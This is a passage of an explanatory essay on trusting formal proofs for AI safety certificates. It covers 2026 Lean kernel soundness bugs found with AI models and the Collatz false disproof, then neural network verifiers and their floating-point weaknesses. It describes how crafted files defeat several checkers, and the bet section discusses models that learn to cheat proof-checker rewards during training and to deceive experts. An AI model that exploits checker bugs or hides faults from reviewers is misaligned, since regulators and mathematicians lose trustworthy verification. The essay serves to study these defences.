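One soundness bug a year did little harm while most users were honest, because the kernel rejects the invalid steps that come from ordinary mistakes. To exploit a soundness bug, a user normally has to build a strange expression that nobody would write by accident, so a determined search might find many more bugs.

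### Stérin's experiment with Claude

In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in several checkers. Two of them, nanoda and Lean4Lean, are alternatives to Lean's official kernel.

| Checker | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| Lean4Lean | 1 |

Lean's kernel comes out well ahead of Rocq's in the table, but part of the difference may come from the hints that experts provided. Stérin warned that these were better for Rocq than for Lean, and someone who knows which parts of a kernel have caused trouble before can save a model much searching.

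A score of zero also depends on the model used. If Opus 4.6 had a 30% chance of finding a certain bug in one attempt, three independent attempts would all miss it about a third of the time, and no number of attempts would reveal a bug beyond the model's ability. The Rocq result is much easier to interpret, because seven proofs of False show that the kernel had exploitable faults, whatever help the model received. The Lean result shows only that one model failed with the hints it was given, and within four months people working with newer models had succeeded.

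### A bug that needed a malicious program

On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had not checked certain definitions for variables that nothing in the definition introduces.

According to Lean (2026), an attacker could use the bug only by running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is a program that runs while Lean builds a proof. Mathematicians use metaprograms to add notation and automate routine steps, but these programs can do almost anything other programs can, including change how Lean reads a theorem. A malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's process already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the developers did not regard the bug as a new line of attack.

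The Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter procedure for anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs, a category in which it includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The procedure uses a program called Comparator:

1. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem in a separate file, the challenge, on a machine she trusts.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, so any metaprograms in it run there.
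3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it has Lean's kernel, an external checker such as nanoda, or both go through the exported proof.
5. It confirms that the theorem in the export is the one in the challenge.

The checkers read only the export, as with de Bruijn's proof objects, so whatever a metaprogram did to Lean's notation or memory stays in the sandbox. Comparator therefore blocked the attack Hulin found. It also stops an author from substituting an easier theorem, much as the small teaching program at Peano Lab prevents this by storing the user's original goal.

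The manual lists what people must still assume: Lean's logic is sound, Comparator works, the sandbox is secure, no bug affects every checker, and the challenge contains no mistakes. Three days after the release of 4.32.1, somebody published a proof that the checkers wrongly accepted.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz procedure halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Nobody has proved it or found an exception.

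On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Kumar's company uses the verified checker Candle, and he made the disproof part of its launch, so he had a reason to show that an unverified kernel can accept a false proof.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes much of the explanation by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose definition refers to lists of trees. Some types have a parameter that their members never use. When the kernel expanded a nested definition into a simpler one, such parameters disappeared, so the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. Someone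 could therefore supply an expression that broke Lean's rules and go on to derive False.

An ordinary user could not have triggered the bug by accident. Lean's front end, which translates the user's text for the kernel, checks those parameters and reports the error. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Comparator did not protect against this error because the faulty definition was part of the proof. The definition was still there as plain data after the export, and the kernel made the same mistake with it outside the sandbox, without needing a metaprogram to be running.

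Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, should have rejected the false disproof because it checked the parameters that Lean's kernel ignored. But nanoda had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that extract one component from a record. It did not verify the name of the record's type. The false disproof combined the two bugs by putting an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel did not check.

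On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it as version 4.32.2 the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and Bailey's project had fixed it about a week before the report on Lean's kernel. The latest version of nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both discoveries happened then because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Both explanations could be true. In either case, anyone who relies on an old version is at risk, because attackers can learn exactly what to exploit from a public bug report.

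De Moura described the error as a mistake in the code rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. He concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two separate bugs, but that users need to keep both checkers up to date. Lean4Lean, which follows the official kernel closely, had the same bug.

Paulson drew a lesson from the same case about how much a kernel should do. Lean's kernel has to handle inductive types and recursive functions, and evaluates those functions as it checks proofs. HOL Light and Isabelle leave most of this to programs outside the kernel that build each new type from a few simple definitions and prove that it behaves as intended. A bug in one of those programs can make a definition fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. In his title, Paulson asks why other systems put all of this work in the kernel.

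Lean's kernel evaluates functions directly, which makes large calculations fast, and many users want proofs to contain programs they can run. These are good reasons for a working mathematician to prefer Lean's design. A regulator who only wants to know whether a certificate is valid has much less need for these features, and the July bug was in the kind of code that a smaller kernel leaves out.

### What the developers found next

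The July case set off a wider review. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code, including the two July fixes. The developers labelled five of the twelve as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of those five problems could let a false theorem pass Comparator if the official kernel was the only checker. One was the Collatz bug, and the other concerned how the kernel recognised whether a type belonged to Lean's class of statements or to its classes of data.

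Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, and Lean (2026) published the fixes on 14 September in version 4.34.0. Each proof needed a deliberately constructed input, so none threatened people who check only their own work.

One fault was in how Lean's kernel reused earlier equality checks. Lean's test for whether two expressions are equal never confirms a false equation, but it sometimes misses a true one. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so whether it accepted that A equals C could depend on whether it had already compared A with B and B with C. A crafted proof exploited this to create a definition whose parts did not fit together, then used that definition to prove False. An OpenAI agent later wrote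 two different exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

Another fault allowed data to be extracted from a proof. Lean must prevent this because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If two such proofs contained different numbers, extracting them would make it possible to prove those numbers equal. The kernel had a guard against this, which it applied after determining that something was a statement. When it could not determine this, it assumed the thing was not a statement instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped the guard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

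The remaining fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for programs written in Lean, rather than in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when none remain. It stored this count as a 32-bit number, which wraps around after about four billion values. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the count wrap around, corrupt the object, and use the corruption to prove False. A proof that the kernel's source code follows Lean's rules would not have revealed this fault unless it also covered the runtime.

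The same release blocks the use of older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore already included GMP as well as the short list of inference rules.

### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

On 9 September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the company's researchers noticed it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of reviewing code. Lean appeared to accept a proof of the theorem that was only a few lines long, whereas the full formalisation announced by Anthropic took 13 million lines.

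The fault was in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Lean has two versions of many such functions, a logical definition that the kernel uses in proofs and compiled code that runs much faster. When the requested part began at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Someone could use both versions to prove that an empty text was not empty.

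The kernel behaved correctly. Lean lets users bring the results of compiled code into a proof, but it records each one as an extra axiom. Listing the axioms behind the false theorem would have shown the three standard ones and a fourth that named the computation. According to the Lean manual, external checkers cannot confirm these results because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

This fault is much less worrying than the one behind the Collatz disproof, because a reader can find it with one command. Still, someone who only looks for the blue tick in the editor may learn little from an accepted proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

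### How much a second checker adds

In late November, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reassured readers that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is true of most bugs, but how much protection it gives depends on who wrote the proof.

Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand of the bad proofs that people send them. Let A be the event that the first checker accepts a bad proof, and B the event that the second one does. Then

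$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where the last term is the chance that the second checker accepts a proof that has already fooled the first. Independent errors would keep this chance at one in a thousand, but Knight and Leveson's experiment gives little reason to expect them. Other values give very different results:

| Chance that the second checker accepts what fooled the first | Bad proofs that pass both |
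|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 in 5 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Certain (the author built the file to fool both) | 1 in 1,000 |

The figure of two in five comes from the events of 2026. The release notes from July to September describe five faults in Lean's official kernel or runtime that mattered to people checking untrusted proofs. Nanoda, or a recent version of it, accepted a proof that exploited one of them in two cases:

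| Fixed in Lean | Fault | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Unchecked parameters in nested types | Free of this fault, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz file because of another |
| 10 August | Misjudged class of a type | Protected its users |
| 14 September | Answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both known exploits |
| 14 September | Missing guard on data inside proofs | Accepted the false proof |
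| 14 September | Memory counter that wrapped around | Not affected, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

Five cases are far too few to estimate a rate reliably, and Kumar's file was written to pass both checkers. Still, the results in the table don't suggest a rate as low as one in a thousand. Nanoda stopped three of the five attacks, so it was well worth running.

Even the last row of the arithmetic underestimates the risk from a deliberate attack. The rate of one in a thousand applies to an ordinary stream of bad proofs. An author who has found a bug in each checker, and a way to exploit both in one file, can pass both checkers every time. The relevant number is then the chance that the author finds such a combination before somebody fixes the bugs.

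Finding a bug in each of two checkers is not always enough to get a false proof past both, because each checks the whole file. Nanoda will usually reject the step that exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. The Collatz bug was unusually useful to an attacker because the kernel did not check the unused parameter at all, so it could contain anything, including an expression chosen to exploit a bug in another checker. A bug that makes a checker check an expression incorrectly is harder to combine with another, since the same expression must satisfy two sets of faulty rules.

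More checkers make the attacker's task harder still. The Lean Kernel Arena, the public test page on which Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs, lists several that people can run on an exported file. But their chances of failure rise together as AI systems improve. Suppose that a weak model has a 20% chance of finding a usable bug in any given checker, that a strong model has an 80% chance, and that the regulator thinks the author is equally likely to be using either. Each checker then has a 50% chance of being beaten. If she treats five checkers as independent, she will calculate a chance of $0.5^5$, or about 3%, that all of them fail. The correct figure is

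$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^5) \approx 16\%,$$

because in the case that matters the author has the strong model and uses it on every checker. This calculation also assumes that the author can always combine the bugs it finds, which makes 16% too high. The real chance could lie on either side of her estimate, and she has no good way to find out which.

The regulator can guard against checker bugs by keeping the exported proof, which is a data file, and rechecking it whenever someone fixes a checker. A false certificate that passed in July would then fail in August. The AI system might have been running for a month by then, so this works best if the regulator can withdraw approval and nothing irreversible has happened.

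### A bet on whether a false proof will fool experts

After OpenAI reported its bugs, two people who work with formal methods made a $256 bet. Max, who has a background in applied security and formal methods, bet that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof would mislead experts for at least two days. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library, took the other side.

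For Max to win, the proof must pass Comparator and attract attention, for example as a supposed solution to an important problem. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. They must then take at least 48 hours to discover that the proof exploits a bug or that its formal statement differs subtly from the intended one.

Max's main reason is how companies train AI systems. Reinforcement learning needs a quick, automatic way to reward success, and a proof checker supplies one, so companies have a strong incentive to train models on huge numbers of Lean problems. But models trained this way repeatedly learn to cheat, and a model that finds a soundness bug can collect the reward for every problem, including the impossible ones. Max notes that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its models found the September bugs because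 someone asked them to look or because they were cheating during training. His experience in security has also taught him that no system is completely safe, since attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips.

Dalrymple suggests that a reward from a trusted kernel is much harder to cheat than a reward from tests. This is probably true, since cheating the kernel requires a bug. But training rewards whatever the kernel accepts, including proofs that exploit a bug. A model that has learned to defeat both Lean and the tools meant to detect cheating may also have become good at deceiving people, which worries Max and Thomas more than any false theorem.

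Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he doubts that they can hide the evidence from experts for two days. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code, because the front end makes the check that the kernel missed. People could automate this test for every definition in a file. Metaprograms that change how Lean works also have to call certain distinctive functions, which a text search can find. Once Comparator has exported a proof, experts can examine the data in many ways without running any of the attacker's code.

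Thomas worries most about the length of proofs. People can read a short proof line by line, but an AI system can produce a hundred million lines, and a small fault in them would be hard to notice.

The Collatz disproof is a weak precedent for either side. Three days passed between its publication and Gopinathan's report, but Max concedes that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. The result was also very suspicious to begin with. A false proof of something experts already believe would attract less suspicion, and most developers who submit a safety certificate will be claiming something everybody hopes is true.

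### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, which he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Belief in the hypothesis therefore rests, for now, almost entirely on proof checkers.

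A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had built it and obtained the same exported file. Volunteers had put the statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted in Mathlib long before, in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the export.

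Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a record of his own checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 modules passed, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom list rules out the trick that Trail of Bits found. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that nanoda took about 28 minutes, and that Lean4Lean accepted everything after Sutherland raised a computation limit that had stopped it on five modules.

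According to the full statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Without those proofs, the confidence would have the same weakness as any other argument from several checkers, since an AI system had written most of the file and nobody had read it. The proofs go further than the verification of Lean4Lean, which did not yet cover inductive types when Carneiro described it. A logical error like the one behind the Collatz disproof should be impossible in such a checker, however cleverly someone writes the file.

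As with Candle, people must trust set theory and whatever software checked the proofs. Unless those proofs extend to the compiled programs, people must also trust the compiler and the runtime, where the memory counter went wrong. An attacker would therefore have to find a fault in one of these and also make the same file pass all the other checkers. This is much stronger evidence than agreement among a number of independent programs.

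The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A developer with a new AI system to sell is unlikely to wait that long, so a regulator would usually have to decide using only the checkers' results and whatever her experts could find in the meantime.

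## What has been proved about neural networks

Even with checkers she trusts, a regulator still needs a proof for them to check. People who design a program can usually explain why it works, and that explanation often becomes the proof. The toy car's invariant, for example, is the reason for its braking rule written as a formula. But a neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs look right. Nobody has a reason for any particular number, so there is usually no ready-made invariant.

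Network verifiers are programs that try to prove or refute a property of a network for every input in a given range. They divide the inputs into cases, which works well for small networks, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

### A network with two neurons

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple function, usually over many layers. The most common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1:

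$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The fastest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. So does $h_2$, which means $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the specification. Because the method treats each range separately, it allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1, which is impossible since $h_1$ is 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and $h_2$ is 1 only in the reverse case.

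Splitting the inputs into two halves recovers the bound $y \le 1$. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_1$ is zero and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to at least one half, so the bound holds everywhere. The split helps because each ReLU is linear within each half, which reduces the problem to linear inequalities.

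### The certificate

A verifier could simply print "proved" at this point, but then the regulator would have to trust the verifier. A certificate lets a much simpler program confirm the result. It starts from the supposition that some input breaks the specification, so that $y \ge 1.5$, and derives a contradiction in each half:

| Fact | Half where $x_1 \ge x_2$ | Half where $x_1 \le x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
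| The larger input is at most 1 | $1 - x_1 \ge 0$ | $1 - x_2 \ge 0$ |
| The smaller input is at least 0 | $x_2 \ge 0$ | $x_1 \ge 0$ |
| The supposed violation | $y - 1.5 \ge 0$ | $y - 1.5 \ge 0$ |
| What the network computes | $x_1 - x_2 - y = 0$ | $x_2 - x_1 - y = 0$ |
| Sum of the four lines | $-0.5 \ge 0$ | $-0.5 \ge 0$ |

Adding the four lines cancels every variable and leaves a false statement about numbers. Each line has a weight of 1 here, but in general the certificate lists a weight for each line, and the weights on inequalities can't be negative. Gyula Farkas proved over a century ago that whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, some choice of weights produces a contradiction like this one. Finding the weights takes an optimisation algorithm, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

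The whole certificate is a tree with one split and a list of weights on each of its two branches. The checker also has to confirm that the branches cover every input, because a certificate that left out the half where $x_1 \le x_2$ could have correct arithmetic and still prove nothing about those inputs.

### Why the number of branches can grow exponentially

Verifying a network with $n$ ReLUs may require as many as $2^n$ branches, one for each choice of which ReLUs output zero. For 300 neurons, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that the problem is NP-complete even for simple bounds on the inputs and outputs of ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

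A counterexample to a claim about a network is always short, because it is just an input. Nobody knows how to guarantee a short proof that no counterexample exists, and finding a way would settle whether NP equals coNP, an open problem in the theory of computation. Checking a certificate may therefore be slow, because the length of the proof may be exponential in the size of the network.

In practice, verifiers avoid most of the branches by computing better bounds. Instead of a range for each neuron, they keep a straight line that the neuron's output never rises above. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, one such line is $(z+1)/2$. Applied to both neurons of the small network, it gives

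$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \;=\; 1,$$

which proves the specification without any split. The lines keep track of which inputs push a neuron up and which push it down, so the inputs can cancel.

They don't always cancel. If we change the second neuron to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the largest possible output is still 1, but the lines now give an upper bound of 1.5. To prove that the output is at most 1.25, a verifier has to split the inputs by whether $x_1 \le x_2$. If so, the first neuron is zero and the second is at most 1, so the bound holds. In the other half the lines still give 1.5, so the verifier splits again, on whether $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1, which produces a tree with three leaves. The output is then $2x_1 - 1$ on one side and $x_1 - x_2$ on the other, and neither exceeds 1.

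Branch and bound is a method that computes bounds, splits the regions where they are inconclusive, and repeats. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this for tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. As the regions shrink, the linear bounds fit the network more closely. A poor choice of where to split wastes time but can't make a false property look true, much as a bad tactic in a proof assistant can't make a working kernel accept an invalid proof.

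### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

The standard early test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One version uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs are scores for different turns. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked properties of these networks with Reluplex, which extended a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLUs. One property was that the network doesn't report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

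ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller tests in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers that began in 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that each ACAS Xu property now gets 116 seconds. The other tests cover a wide range of properties and sizes:

| Benchmark | What the verifier has to prove | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
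|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | A controller never leaves a set of safe states | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| safeNLP | A classifier gives the right label to variants of a sentence | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice meets fixed rules | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | An image keeps its label after tiny changes | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | The distance estimated from a generated image is close to the one requested | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
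| VGGNet16 | An image keeps its label after changes to some or all pixels | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The parameter counts alone are misleading. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table but has only 18 test cases, and in the easiest, only one pixel varies. The ViT benchmark uses transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, but its designers made them shallow and narrow so that verification might succeed. These transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

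Most of the image properties are local. They require the label of one particular photograph to stay the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount, often 1/255 of the brightness range. Each photograph therefore needs its own proof.

The cersyve properties are much closer to what a regulator wants. A network learns a function that marks some states of a system as safe, similar to the toy car's invariant. The verifier then has to prove that no marked state breaks the rules and that the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. Together, these properties cover runs of any length that start in a marked state. As with any other safety proof, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the system. The states in these tests have at most six dimensions.

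safeNLP shows how a proof about language can be narrower than it sounds. One of its two datasets concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark's designers draw a box around the numbers for several paraphrases. The verifier proves that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. It proves nothing about the language model that produced the numbers, and someone may phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box.

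In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Participants vote on which benchmarks count, so this 94% success rate can't be generalized to all neural networks. One contributor separately ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to be provably robust. About 5% remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds per property, and almost 15% did for the hardest network.

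Such training also lowers accuracy, so a developer who wants a proof may have to accept a network that makes more mistakes. One of these networks labels 57% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35% keep their correct label when each pixel changes by up to 8/255.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guessed would break even if it were right about 94% of the time. That accuracy is far too low for a safety certificate. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Some of these may be missing or faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs.

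False proofs are hard to catch. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it. If no tool finds such an input, a false "proved" result counts as correct. Some benchmarks address this by including problems with known answers. SoundnessBench, for instance, includes networks with known counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so any proof a verifier reports for those networks must be wrong.

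Vibecheck, the tool in second place, makes the problem more pressing because its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It solved 3,108 cases, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. That is a good record on test problems, but it is the kind of evidence Tymoczko described, about how a program has behaved so far. With certificates, it would not matter who wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call requiring certificates a long-term goal, so for now the competition accepts a verifier's report that a property holds without one.

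### Verifiers that produce certificates

Isac and colleagues showed in 2022 that certificates for networks like those in ACAS Xu need not require much computation. They modified the verifier Marabou to record its splits, the weights for each leaf, and lemmas, which are bounds that follow from a ReLU rather than from adding equations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, then its input is at most 5. The checker goes through the tree, confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU, checks each lemma against a list of permitted rules, and computes the sum at each leaf.

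The test used 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou found 113 of the properties to be true, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per property. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. Checking was usually faster than solving, "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which presumably means it took about a third as long.

The checker rejected only 77 leaves, but they were spread over 16 of the 113 proofs, and one rejected leaf makes a proof incomplete. Isac and colleagues attributed the rejections to rounding errors in Marabou. They passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each one in under 20 seconds, which showed that all 113 answers were correct.

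The certificates did not cover Marabou's simplification of a query, which happens before it starts recording, so an error there would not show up in the proof. Isac and colleagues also switched off several of Marabou's techniques for tightening bounds because they had not yet added proof production to them. The 5.7% figure probably excludes any slowdown this caused.

The checker was a C++ program that rounded numbers in its own calculations. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a programming language and prover. Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if Imarabou finds a contradiction at a leaf, the equations and bounds at that leaf have no solution.

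That theorem covers the arithmetic, which they call the core. For a complete guarantee, they would also have to prove that the program accepts a tree only if its branches cover every case, and a lemma only if it is valid. They proved several of the facts needed for this and left the full result for later. As they expected, the more reliable checker handles large proofs less well. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses that problem by making the proofs smaller.

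A regulator must also confirm that the equations in the certificate describe the right network. In proof-carrying code, the host derives the formula to be proved from the program it is about to run. *TorchLean* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks by defining them inside the proof assistant Lean and checking certificates produced elsewhere against that definition. A certificate for a network with, say, the wrong attention mask is, in the paper's words, "still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". TorchLean does not verify the fast routines that run the network on real hardware, so a proved property can fail there even when the equations are right.

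### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat networks as if they computed with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip and the software.

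Someone could exploit this to defeat the certificate for the small network. Suppose a developer adds a component that computes

$$s = 1 - \big((10^8 + 1) - 10^8\big)$$

and changes the output to $y + 2s$. In real arithmetic $s$ is zero, so the output is still at most 1 and the proof goes through. On a machine that adds from left to right in 32 bits, $s$ is 1, and the output is at least 2 for every input. The network then breaks the specification all the time, although the certificate is valid. Imarabou's exact arithmetic would not help, because the certificate is correct about the network it describes.

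Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point error can make two verifiers give wrong results. For one, they found inputs to an ordinary trained network that contradicted the verifier's robustness results. For the other, they constructed a network that triggered the error. Ordinary networks can therefore be affected, at least when an input lies very close to the boundary between two labels.

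Several verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough. Such a verifier correctly bounds what the network would output with perfect precision, but users need a bound on what the deployed network outputs, which may vary between runs. The researchers built networks whose behavior depends on features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

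If a network wasn't built to exploit rounding errors, the practical remedy is to leave a margin between its proven maximum output and the safety limit. The original two-neuron network has a proven maximum of 1 and a limit of 1.5, and rounding changes its output by less than a millionth, so rounding can't push it past the limit. But someone has to prove a bound on the rounding error for the hardware and software in use, and Szász and colleagues argue that this takes much more computation. A regulator could reduce the work by specifying the chip, the software and the order of operations, but would need a new proof whenever any of them changed.

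VNN-COMP's organisers faced the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a counterexample. Since 2026 they have run each proposed input on a fixed version of one program. If an input breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that proposed it gets full points, but the input can't be used to show that another tool's proof was wrong. They concede that this program also rounds, so borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for proofs that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

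### What people have proved about language models

Language models are harder to verify than image classifiers, both because they are larger and because a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Splitting on the sign of each neuron therefore no longer leaves a linear problem. Trying every input is also infeasible. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible sequences of just eight tokens.

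*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tried to replace brute force with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers, with one layer of attention and nothing else, to output the largest of several numbers. They then proved lower bounds on how often the transformers were right.

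A simple proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, that takes nearly 17 million runs, and each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. If attention goes mainly to the largest number, and the network then mostly copies what it attends to, the proof can bound the error of each part separately and combine the bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

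The proofs got shorter, but the method has a problem that Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for all of a network's weights, and the proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder does as much harm as possible at every step. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.9, and ten unexplained parts each shift the lead up or down by 0.1. The network gives the wrong answer only if all ten reduce the lead, which happens about once in a thousand cases if the directions are random. The proof fails because it has to allow for that case. A larger network has many more such parts. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases, but a regulator who fears a hostile system can't assume that the errors will be random.

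A successful proof of this kind bounds only the network's average error. A network proved right on at least 95% of inputs can still fail on up to 5% of them, and someone who controls its inputs may be able to choose those on which it fails.

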